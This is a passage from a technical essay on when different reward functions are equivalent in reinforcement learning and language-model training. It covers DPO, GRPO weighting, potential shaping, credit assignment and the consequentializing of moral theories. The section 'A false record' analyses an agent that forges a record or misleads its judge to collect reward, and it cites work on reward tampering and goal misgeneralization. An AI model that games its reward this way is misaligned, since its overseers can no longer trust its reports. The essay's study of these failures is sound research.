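Doubling the reward while keeping the penalty κ fixed can turn a model that usually lies into one that usually tells the truth. The scale of a learned reward depends partly on the annotators. If they agree more often, the fitted rewards differ more, and the same κ constrains the model less.

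Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the logarithmic formula to avoid needing a separate reward model. When we substitute the formula into the model of the annotator, Z(x) cancels and the probability of each choice depends only on π and π_ref, so developers can fit π to the comparisons directly. DPO can still represent every class of rewards, because each class contains exactly one reward of the form κ log(π/π_ref). Choosing that reward is a canonicalization. In the example with κ = 1, it changes the rewards 1 and −1 to 1.51 and −0.49, which still differ by 2.

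In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward have the same optimum, but they may not come equally close to it. In a test with a 6-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning.

### From whole responses to tokens

This derivation treats a whole response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues repeat it for tokens and widen the class to potential shaping. Their central equation is

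κ log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where V* is the optimal value with the penalty included, and is zero at the end of a response. This is the equation for the log-policy from inverse reinforcement learning, with a reference model added. When we sum it over a response, the values telescope and leave the total reward minus V*(x). That last term depends only on the prompt, so the token-level class agrees with the original one on complete responses.

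Shaping can still move reward between tokens. Suppose the model in the example answers "No", which is true, or "Yes", which is a lie, and always adds a full stop. The reward, 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes", arrives with the full stop. V* is then 1 after "No", −1 after "Yes" and −0.51 at the prompt. On the left side of the equation, "No" gets 0 + 1 + 0.51 = 1.51 and the full stop after it gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so all the reward has moved to the word that determines it.

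Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary and the position. The log-ratio on the left side of the equation changed mainly at the wrong words. This evidence is qualitative, and it doesn't show that annotators objected to those particular words. The annotators compared complete responses, so their choices can determine only the totals. How each total is divided among the tokens follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 in every state, so the log-ratio shows where the expected result changes.

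A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. If we interpret the logits as Q-values, this addition changes the reward they imply by a shaping term, and the added number corresponds to the potential. Every language model is therefore optimal for a class of token rewards, however it was trained.

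The theorem by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues covers only comparisons of complete responses to the same prompt, since comparisons of fragments can reveal shaping.

### Rewards for the answer and for the steps

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can reward only the final answer, for instance with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, or they can score each step. Researchers call these approaches outcome supervision and process supervision, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares them.

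Rewarding a whole response and rewarding each of its tokens give the same objective if, for any given prompt, the sum of the token rewards differs from the whole-response reward by the same amount for every response. *RED* (2024) describes a method that spreads a score for the whole response over its tokens in a way that meets this condition.

Suppose instead that a developer keeps the reward of 1 for a correct answer and adds 0.3 for each valid step. A correct answer after two valid steps receives 1.6, but a wrong answer after six receives 1.8. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which is about rewards that language models write for other agents, warns that repeated bonuses can favour long trajectories. Giving each bonus only once, when the agent reaches a milestone, stops the accumulation but can still change which trajectory scores higher.

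Rewarding changes in the estimated chance of success avoids the problem. Let the potential of an unfinished response be the estimated probability that it will end in a correct answer, and the potential of a finished response be 0. If the estimate goes from 0.4 at the prompt to 0.7 after a good step, then to 0.2 after a bad one, the steps earn 0.3 and −0.5. The answer then earns 0.8 if it is correct and −0.2 if it is wrong. The total reward is 0.6 for a correct answer and −0.4 for a wrong one, which still differ by 1. Inaccurate estimates would change the reward for each step but not this difference.

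Jia and colleagues prove that if the step reward is the advantage function of any fixed policy μ, such as the model before training, then the expected total reward of a policy π is J(π) − J(μ). Because J(μ) is fixed, this ranks policies exactly as the original reward does. They also show that using the Q-function of μ as the step reward, as others have done, can change which policy is optimal.

Their counterexample has two steps. The agent first goes left or right, which earns nothing. It can then earn 1 or 0 if it went left, and 2/3 or 1/2 if it went right. The policy μ goes left and always takes the worse option at the second step. The table gives the totals for an agent that takes the better option at the second step.

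| Path | Original reward | Q-function of μ | Advantage of μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of the Q-values goes right and loses 1/3 of the original reward. This happens because the Q-value of the first step already includes the reward that μ would get at the second step, and the agent is then rewarded again for the second step. The example disproves a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the practice does harm. The double counting also favours longer responses. If each step earns the estimated chance of success instead of the change in it, a response with ten steps at 0.5 earns 5, while a response with three steps at 0.9 earns 2.7.

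### How much step scores help

Two kinds of feedback with the same objective may still need different amounts of data. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that are polynomial in the number of steps H. They fit a step reward to the total rewards of recorded trajectories by least squares and bound the resulting error in any policy's expected return. The bound grows as H^(3/2) and shrinks as 1/√n with n trajectories. It also depends on a coverage number C, the largest factor by which the new policy visits any state and action more often than the policy that produced the data. Standard results for process supervision depend on C too.

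It is surprising that totals suffice, because errors on different steps could cancel in the sum. But if many trajectories pass through the same state and continue in different ways, errors before that state can't cancel the errors after it on all of them. This doesn't help in the token process, because texts that have diverged never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes essentially the corresponding factor for whole trajectories. The bound is therefore weak for long texts. If a new model gives each of twenty tokens twice its old probability, C is already about a million.

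Some experimental evidence favours scoring each step of a solution over scoring only the final answer. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that judges candidate solutions to mathematics problems, on human labels for every step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over training on final answers at about 8%. The verifier assessed solutions from a separate model, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of step rewards on a model trained to maximize them.

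### Potentials in recent training methods

Several methods from 2026 build step rewards from potentials, but few meet all the conditions of the theorem by Ng and colleagues. *TACO* (2026) trains models that use tools by testing whether the model's answer would be correct before and after a tool call, and rewarding the difference. The researchers call the link to shaping a soundness argument rather than a guarantee, because the test only approximates the value of a state and they normalize the rewards afterwards.

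*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which uses the proof-checking program Lean, makes a similar reservation. The ideal potential would be an increasing function of a state's true value, so that valid steps earn a positive reward, the first error earns a negative one, and later steps earn no reward. The researchers don't have the true value, so they use this potential only as a guide to what a good step reward should look like.

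*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of the reasoning so far as its potential, with 0 for the bare prompt. The step rewards add up to the score of the finished response. The paper presents a theorem that the optimal policy stays the same, but the potential doesn't meet the end condition because it varies between finished responses. Two correct responses that tie under the original reward no longer tie if their scores differ. If a correct answer earns 1 and the scores stay between 0 and 1, every correct response still does at least as well as every wrong one, so the change mostly affects the choice among correct responses.

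*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on the predicted length of the remaining text. It recommends a fixed predictor because the standard guarantee does not apply directly if the predictor changes along with the policy. Under Devlin and Kudenko's extension, however, the guarantee still holds when the predictor is updated between responses, as long as a single version scores each whole response.

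### Weighting prompts against one another

The DPO class allows a separate constant for each prompt but not a separate scale. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), changes both. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1-Zero. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a response with reward R gets the advantage

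(R − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation come from the rewards in its group. Every token of the response gets the same advantage.

Subtracting the mean reward of a group of G responses is harmless. It works like subtracting a function of the prompt, except that the mean includes the response's own reward. Including it multiplies the advantages by (G − 1)/G compared with subtracting the mean of the other responses, and this factor is the same for all prompts.

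Dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own scale. The table shows two groups of eight responses, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Group | Correct, mean subtracted | Wrong, mean subtracted | Correct, after division | Wrong, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 4 wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 correct, 1 wrong | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

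Division doubles the advantages in the first group and triples them in the second. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias, because prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model gain weight relative to the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further and describes the formula as loudest on prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the single wrong response, whose advantage is −2.65 compared with −1 in the evenly split group, but not of the group as a whole, where the average size of an advantage is 0.66 compared with 1.

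Liu and colleagues propose to drop the division, in a variant they call Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what each version maximizes when groups are large. If p is the model's success rate on a prompt, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of p over prompts, and GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. A small improvement on a prompt therefore has the weight

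1/√(p(1 − p))

under GRPO, which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99. Under Dr. GRPO it always has the weight 1.

Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, so if some policy can do that, they have the same optimal policies, but they still rank other policies differently. Suppose training can either raise one prompt's success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 or raise another's from 0.9 to 0.97. The first option adds 0.10 to the sum of success rates and the second adds 0.07, so the first is better under Dr. GRPO. On the arcsine scale, the gains are 0.20 and 0.30, so the second is better under GRPO. The two departments in settle-or-wait showed the same effect.

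If training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and that penalty is not normalized, the division also changes the balance between the rewards and the penalty. Dividing the rewards for a prompt by 0.33 has the same effect as cutting the penalty on that prompt to about a third.

Liu and colleagues are concerned about a second division in GRPO, which averages the training signal over the tokens of each response. A wrong response with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore penalizes each token less in a long wrong response and reinforces each token more in a short correct one. They found the same division in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, an older method whose published formula doesn't contain it.

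Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which drops the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses became longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on five test sets. Liu and colleagues report that reasoning performance did not decline. Since Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation, and the results on length mainly concern the division by length.

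*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that comparing responses with their group's mean overstates the advantage of correct responses on easy prompts and understates it on hard ones, whether or not the result is divided by the standard deviation. If all the responses in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The paper considers only the remaining groups. With eight responses and a success rate of 0.9, 43% of groups are entirely correct. In the others, a correct response exceeds the mean by 0.17 on average, although its true advantage is 0.1. At a success rate of 0.1, a correct response exceeds the mean by 0.79 on average, although its true advantage is 0.9.

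This is consistent with the claim by Liu and colleagues that Dr. GRPO is unbiased, which concerns the average over all groups, including those that contribute zero. On that average, the estimate is correct up to the common factor (G − 1)/G. But if a developer replaces the uninformative groups with newly sampled ones, the weights of the prompts change again.

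## Equivalent rewards that train and generalize differently

The criteria so far compare rewards by returns, rankings and policies that are already known. A learning system has to find these by trial and error, and two rewards with the same optimal policies can lead it to make different mistakes as it learns, which may remain if training stops early.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Q-learning is a method that keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After an action a in state s brings a reward R and leads to s′, the learner changes one entry of the table:

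Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The bracket is the error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on the reward that has just arrived.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that store Q-values in tables. One receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ. The other receives only the original rewards, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. If both have the same experiences, they change their Q-values by the same amount at every step.

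The proof is by induction. If the two tables have changed equally so far, the second is still higher by Φ(s) in every state s. In the second learner's error, the term γ max Q(s′, a′) is therefore higher by γΦ(s′), and the subtracted term Q(s, a) is higher by Φ(s). The net difference is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping reward that the first learner receives. The errors are therefore equal, and the tables stay Φ(s) apart.

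The learners also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state. This is true of a greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest value, an ε-greedy learner, which occasionally takes a random action instead, and a learner that uses the Boltzmann rule. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa, which updates its Q-values using the next action taken rather than the best one. He concludes that a designer with a finite table of Q-values can set their initial values to the potential instead of changing the rewards.

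A poor potential acts as a poor initial guess of the values. In tasks with a distant goal, initial values that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial values keep that growth polynomial.

### The first updates in tell-or-lie

The delayed rewrite of tell-or-lie gives a reward g one step after the act, based on the record. The reward is 1.11 for "told" and −1.11 for "lied". On possible transitions, this delayed reward equals the action-scored reward r plus shaping with the potential −g, so Wiewiora's theorem applies. The table shows learners that tell the truth, lie, and then tell the truth twice, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9. Each number is the change to the entry for the act just taken.

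| Act | From and to | r, values start at 0 | Delayed rewrite, values start at 0 | Delayed rewrite, values start at g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | blank to told | +0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Lie | told to lied | −0.50 | +0.56 | −0.50 |
| Truth | lied to told | +0.50 | −0.31 | +0.50 |
| Truth | told to told | +0.50 | +0.81 | +0.50 |

Under r, the first truthful answer gets credit immediately. It gets none under the delayed rewrite with values of 0, because the reward of 1.11 arrives on the next step and raises the value of the lie instead. The value of telling the truth in "blank" changes only when the agent starts a second run there and tells the truth again. It then rises by 0.36, because "told" now has a positive value.

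The last column shows that the starting values account for the whole difference. A learner whose entries start at 1.11 in "told" and −1.11 in "lied" already assigns a higher value to an honest record, so the first truthful answer gets credit as soon as it leads to "told". Conversely, training on the delayed rewrite from values of 0 is like training on r from values that are low for "told" and high for "lied".

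Exploration normally corrects such a start, but a greedy learner may never recover. Suppose its first act in "told" under the delayed rewrite is a lie. The value of lying there rises above 0, while the value of telling the truth, which is untried in that state, stays at 0, so the learner keeps lying from "told". From "lied" it eventually settles on the truth, so it alternates between the two. Starting from "blank", that policy has a return of 0.53, compared with 10 for constant honesty. Telling the truth once in "told" as exploration would be enough to correct this, because it would raise the entry for the truth to about 0.82, above the 0.58 that lying is worth there. Under r, the same first lie lowers the value of lying to −0.5, and the greedy learner switches to the truth without any exploration.

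### Where the theorem stops

A neural network doesn't store a separate value for each state, so correcting one estimate also changes others, and there is no simple way to add a potential to its starting values state by state. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for networks, for arbitrary learning rules or for policies that depend on the absolute level of the values. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict".

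The delayed rewrite also requires the network to read the record, because the best return depends on what the record shows. Under r, the best return in tell-or-lie is the same whatever the record shows, so a network can ignore it. If the network can't read the record, Q-learning fails completely under the delayed rewrite. When the agent explores by choosing each act independently of the last, each reward depends on the previous act and is the same on average whether the agent tells the truth or lies now, so the network learns the same value for both acts. Under r, the same network would learn values of 10 and 8.

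Even a learner that uses a table needs more experience when there are more states. Tell-or-lie needs two table entries in its original form and six with the three records. A learner on the augmented states has to find out separately for each record that telling the truth is better.

Training programs often clip rewards, which can give equivalent reward functions different best policies. Programs that learn Atari video games, for example, usually replace each reward with −1, 0 or 1, according to its sign. In settle-or-wait, a potential of −2 on "open" gave a reward of 3 for settling and 0.2 for each wait, and settling was best. After clipping, both rewards are 1. Settling then earns a total of 1 and waiting forever earns 10, so waiting becomes the best policy.

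Scale matters for a similar reason. If we multiply all rewards and all starting values in a table by 100, every later value is 100 times larger and the greedy choices stay the same. But a network usually starts with small outputs whatever the rewards are, and Adam, a common optimizer, adjusts the weights by steps of roughly the same size whether the errors are large or small. With rewards 100 times larger, the outputs have to change much more, so an engineer may have to choose a new learning rate even though the objective is the same.

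Many systems store past transitions and train on them repeatedly. If the potential changes after a transition is stored, the program must update both potential terms in the stored reward or neither. Suppose a stored wait in settle-or-wait has a shaping reward of −0.2, from a potential of 2 on "open", and this potential later rises to 3. Updating both terms gives −0.3. Updating only the term for arrival gives 0.7, a bonus for waiting that no matching deduction cancels. Bahrpeyma points out that even the consistent update gives the learner a sequence of different shaped tasks instead of the single process that Devlin and Kudenko's theorem describes.

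### How much the choice matters in practice

Recent experiments have compared rewards that differ only by a constant shift, with the potential kept at zero where an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the first update. If all entries have the starting value q, an action's value rises after its first trial only if

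R′ > (1 − γ)q,

where R′ is the shaped reward. A useful potential should meet this condition for good actions and fail it for bad ones. The delayed rewrite with q = 0 does neither, since every act in "told" brings 1.11 and every act in "lied" −1.11.

The first test used a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal values as the potential. As in settle-or-wait, this gives the best actions a shaped reward of 0 and the others a negative one. A learner whose values started at 0 found the route quickly but took much longer to follow it reliably. Learners that started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. A learner that starts at 1 has to try every action, often several times. For a learner that starts at −1, whatever action it tries first tends to look better than the untried ones, so it may repeat a bad choice.

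A constant shift b can compensate for the starting values. In a second test, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 0.95, Müller and Kudenko tried several shifts with starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value q, only the shift b = 0.05q led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. All the shifts define the same objective, so the difference came entirely from training. The potential in this test described the route perfectly, which made the effect of a wrong shift easy to see but probably larger than it would be with an ordinary, imperfect potential.

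The shift also mattered with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, each step carries a penalty of 1. The system solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and the shift of 1, which cancels that penalty, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole, shaping with a shift of 0 or below helped, but with any positive shift the system hardly learned.

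Compensation can cause problems when an episode ends. When each step in the grid gives a reward of −1, the recommended shift gives ordinary states a potential near −20, so any ending, including one caused by the time limit, adds a bonus of about 20. In some runs, the learner kept returning to the place where the time limit had once ended an episode. The optimal policy was unchanged, but the learners in those runs did not find it within the steps allowed.

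In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set the potential to a scaling factor η times the learner's current estimate of each state's value, and update it throughout training. They prove that no fixed potential produces the same updates, so the method isn't equivalent to choosing better initial values. On 40 Atari games, with 10 million steps per run and five runs per setting, the method raised the median score from 45% to 60% of human level. It improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in 6.

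These game-by-game counts use the best of six values of η for each game, which favours the method. The convergence proof also doesn't cover these runs. It requires η below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at the discount of 0.99 that Adamczyk and colleagues used, but the smallest value they tried was 0.5. The values that worked best in their small grid tests were also above this limit.

Jeon and colleagues found that using potentials sped up training only slightly on a simulated humanoid robot. Their baseline reward encouraged the robot to follow commands to run and turn, and penalized jerky or strenuous movement. They added three terms that encouraged it to stay upright, keep its body at a height of 0.60 metres and hold its legs symmetrically. One version rewarded each of these directly at every step, and the other used them as potentials. They trained each version and the baseline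 ten times.

The robot learned to run with all three reward designs, and it reached slightly higher baseline rewards slightly sooner with potentials. The variance between runs was 0.95 with potentials, 1.91 with direct rewards and 2.03 with the baseline alone. With direct rewards, the robot kept its body at a height of 0.596 metres, close to the advised height, while with potentials it ran at 0.639 metres. When the researchers varied the weight of each piece of advice from a tenth to ten times its normal value, potentials gave much more consistent results. The researchers recommend potentials mainly because this makes them easier to tune.

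The direct rewards change the objective, so the version that uses them is not equivalent to the one with potentials. The baseline and the version with potentials are much closer to equivalent, yet they produced visibly different behaviour after the same amount of training. Robots trained on the baseline often ran with their legs turned inward and tended to fall in fast turns, and the potentials corrected the gait.

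The two rewards are only nearly equivalent because the researchers left the discount out of the shaping term, after finding that including it made training unstable. At a discount of 0.99, the bonus Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the correct one plus 0.01Φ(s′), so the agent still receives 1% of the potential directly at every step. For staying upright, this extra reward is one five-hundredth of the reward in the direct version. It seems too small to explain the change of gait, but the experiment doesn't rule this out.

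### Why guidance can save data

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much a good estimate of each state's optimal value can reduce the experience a learner needs. The learner also receives a factor that limits how far the true value can exceed the estimate. It uses the estimate to scale its exploration bonuses and to cap its optimistic values. Suppose one corridor of a maze can't be worth more than 0.4, while the best route is worth 0.6. After a few visits the learner stops entering that corridor, so it doesn't have to explore the states it can reach only through it.

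The main term of their bound on lost reward grows with the square root of the number of states that the advice can't rule out. Without advice, that number includes all states. If the learner starts in the middle of a maze and the advice excludes one half, this term falls by about 29%, other things being equal. Consistent with this, advice helped a lot in simulations of a double corridor with the goal on one side, and less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. It still helped when the researchers distorted the optimal values by random factors within a limit of 1.5 or 1.9, though much larger distortions slowed learning.

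Gupta and colleagues' result explains what a learner can gain, without a change of objective, from the kind of knowledge a potential can carry. They supply that knowledge without adding a potential to the reward, so the result isn't a theorem about equivalent rewards.

### Moving reward to the act that earned it

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) makes a more radical proposal, prompted by delayed rewards. Suppose an act earns its reward ten steps later, and the learner goes through the same steps in every run. Q-learning passes information about the reward back one step per run, so the act's estimated value first changes in the eleventh run. With a learning rate of 0.1, that first change is the reward times 0.1¹¹. *RUDDER* proves that the number of updates needed to correct such estimates grows exponentially with the delay.

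Reward redistribution moves reward between the steps of an episode without changing the episode's total. Without discounting, this preserves the optimal policies. In the ideal case, the reward for each step equals the change in the expected total, and the expected future reward is zero. An agent can then compare actions by their average immediate reward.

Suppose an agent answers three questions and receives its whole reward at the end, with 1 for each truth and −1 for each lie. It tells the truth half the time, so its expected total starts at 0. If it tells the truth, lies and then tells the truth again, the expected total goes to 1, 0 and 1. Redistribution rewards each answer with the change it makes to the expected total, instead of giving one reward at the end. The changes are 1, −1 and 1, which are the same rewards the agent would get under r.

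In practice, Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a network to predict the total reward from the whole sequence of states and actions, then use the changes in its prediction as the new rewards. If the final state contains a record of everything that determines the reward, the network can predict the total from that state alone. The last state then gets the credit instead of the earlier acts that produced it, a difficulty they call explaining away.

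The paper reports large gains on artificial tasks with long delays, and better Atari scores than a standard method, mostly in games with delayed rewards. It also states that learning with potential shaping can remain exponentially slow because shaping keeps the original delayed reward. But learning need not be slow with a very good potential. If the potential equals the optimal values, the shaping term cancels the delayed reward in expectation, as it did in settle-or-wait.

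*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes simpler successors, one of which divides the total equally among all the steps. In the example, each answer would receive 1/3, including the lie. Over many runs, a truth would average 1/3 and a lie −1/3, so the learner could still distinguish them, but the gap would be 2/3 instead of 2, with more noise from the other answers.

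### Rewards for limited agents

If equivalent rewards train differently, a designer can ask which reward works best for a particular agent. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto made this question precise by separating the designer's objective from the reward the agent receives. They defined the optimal reward as the one that makes the agent score highest on the objective over its lifetime, averaged over the environments it may face.

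In one experiment, an agent moves on a grid with food and water in different places. The objective counts the time the agent is not hungry, but the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Agents did better on this objective when their reward also took thirst into account. An agent with unlimited time and computing power would gain nothing from this change, since it could work out for itself that it has to drink to be able to eat.

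Limits on planning have a similar effect, as Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed in 2010. In tell-or-lie, an agent that considers only the next reward tells the truth under r. Under the delayed rewrite it has no reason to, as with a discount of zero, because it would have to look two steps ahead. Conversely, Jeon and colleagues describe work on robots in which a potential based on a good value function let a system learn with a discount of 0, but when the value function was inaccurate, the discount had to be raised again.

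### A false record

So far every record in tell-or-lie has been accurate. Suppose the agent can also forge the record by writing "told" without telling the truth. The action-scored reward now needs a value for forging, and a designer who wants honesty can set it to −1, the same as for lying. The arrival rewrite gives 1 for any arrival in "told", so it rewards forging too. The delayed rewrite gives the same reward one step later.

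| Policy | Return under r | Return under either rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell the truth | 10 | 10 |
| Always lie | −10 | −10 |
| Always forge | −10 | 10 |

If forging also saves effort worth 0.1 each time, the tie breaks, and forging has a return of 11 under the rewrites and −9 under r. Even without the saving, the soft policies differ. At β = 1, an agent tells the truth 79% of the time under r, but under the rewrites it tells the truth 47% of the time and forges just as often. The STARC distance between r and the rewrites, which was 0 before, is now 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, using L₂ norms and a fixed policy that chooses the three acts equally often.

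Random errors in the record would do much less harm than forging, which lets the agent choose when an error happens. If one record in ten were wrong regardless of what the agent did, telling the truth would earn 0.8 on average under the arrival rewrite and lying would earn −0.8, so telling the truth would still be best.

Researchers have studied the general problem as reward tampering. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that a reward-maximizing agent with access to a "delusion box", which lets it alter its own observations, would use it. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues later distinguished tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Forging tampers with the inputs, since it leaves the rule that "told" earns 1 intact and falsifies only the information the rule relies on. One remedy they discuss is to base the reward on an estimate of the true state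 that draws on more than the latest observation.

Scoring the act does not remove the problem in a real system, because a program or person has to judge whether an answer was true. An agent that can mislead the judge can collect the reward for honesty under r as well. The formal definition leaves out this step by treating the action as an input that nobody can falsify. In practice, the advantage of r depends on how reliably the judge can detect the act.

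A designer could also fix the rewrite by adding a "forged" state that records the new act correctly and earns −1. The rewards would then be equivalent again until the agent found a way to falsify that record too.

### Rewards that agreed in training

An agent trained on r and one trained on the arrival rewrite can treat forgery the same way, even though the two functions reward it differently. Suppose the record is a file that is locked during training. Every training transition then has the same reward under both functions. If the two networks also start with the same weights and go through the same random events, they end up identical. If someone later unlocks the file, both will do the same thing with it.

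In such a case, a network's behaviour depends on how it generalizes. In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues studied this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. They still avoided obstacles skilfully, so they had kept their abilities but used them to pursue something other than the coin. In a maze game where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner during training, agents went to that corner even after the researchers moved the cheese. Varying the coin's position in some of the training levels made the failure less common.

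Rohin Shah and colleagues reported related cases the same year. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that did so. When a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed the partner and collected penalties. Researchers call such failures goal misgeneralization because the system learned to pursue something else even though the reward was correct in training.

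In CoinRun, a reward for the coin and a reward for the end of the level agreed on every training transition, just as r and the arrival rewrite agree while records are accurate. The experiments show that neither this kind of agreement nor the designer's formula determines how a network behaves later. They don't show that equivalent rewards produce different goals, because each network trained on a single sequence of numbers that fitted both descriptions. Testing that would require training networks to optimality on rewards that differ by shaping, such as r and the delayed rewrite, and then comparing the networks in a changed environment.

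The formula does matter if the agent continues to receive rewards after the file is unlocked. Once the agent tries forging, r lowers the value it assigns to forging, while the rewrite raises it. The formula also matters for a planner that uses the reward function to evaluate actions it has never tried. With an accurate model of the file, the planner would reject forging under r and accept it under the rewrite.

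## Whether the same verdicts make the same objective

The action-scored reward gives −1 for a lie, and its rewrites penalize a state that records the lie. Moral philosophers debate a similar rewriting. Under a consequentialist theory, an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Other theories forbid some acts, such as lying or breaking a promise, even when they would lead to a better outcome. Philosophers who "consequentialize" such a theory build a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts. They disagree about whether the result is the old theory in a new notation or a different theory with the same verdicts.

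### Turning a ban into a ranking

*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's basic 1993 recipe for restating a moral theory in terms of consequences. The recipe builds the features of acts that the theory treats as relevant into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, no amount of other good can make up for it. The recipe works because an outcome includes everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. Jennie Louise in 2004 and Douglas Portmore in 2007 also argued that it covers all moral theories, or at least all plausible ones.

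Portmore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Consequentializing*, describes a mechanical version called the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot. The procedure ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of all forbidden alternatives. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* does much the same with numbers, giving 0 to each chosen action and −1 to the others.

The ranking often has to differ from person to person. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking one promise each, but only by breaking one of his own. By ordinary moral standards he should keep his promise, although two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal. Abe therefore needs a ranking that counts his own broken promise as worse than the other two together. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder 2017) explains that the ranking may also have to depend on the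 time. If it is wrong for someone to lie now even to prevent many later lies of their own, their ranking must count the present lie as far worse than the future ones.

The action-scored reward r in tell-or-lie is already relative to the agent, since it doesn't score anyone else's lies, but it doesn't amount to a ban on lying. Suppose lying now would let the agent tell the truth on the next two steps, where it would otherwise be forced to lie. The lie loses 2 in reward and the later truths gain 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 = 3.42, so an agent that maximizes r lies. If the discount were below one half, it would refuse every such trade, because all later steps together would count for less than the present one. The rewards of 0 and −1 express a ban at any discount. If a forced lie is excused under the theory, it gets 0, and the agent gains nothing by preventing it.

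### Theories that resist

Brown argues that the recipe has limits. He describes a theory by the alternatives it permits for each agent and each set of available outcomes. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of outcomes whose top-ranked alternatives are always the permitted ones. He proves that this is so if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: agents who face the same alternatives get the same verdicts.
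- No moral dilemmas: at least one alternative is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available.

The ban on promise-breaking violates agent neutrality because Bert, given the same two outcomes as Abe, should choose the one where Abe breaks his promise. An absolute ban on violating rights produces dilemmas if an agent sometimes can't avoid violating someone's rights. Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is satisficing utilitarianism, which permits any outcome with at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative.

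| Well-being in the available outcomes | Permitted |
|---|---|
| 100, 80 and 120 | 100 and 120 |
| 100, 80 and 60 | 100 and 80 |

The outcomes with 100 and 80 are available both times, but the upper row requires a ranking that puts 100 above 80, and the lower row requires a tie between them.

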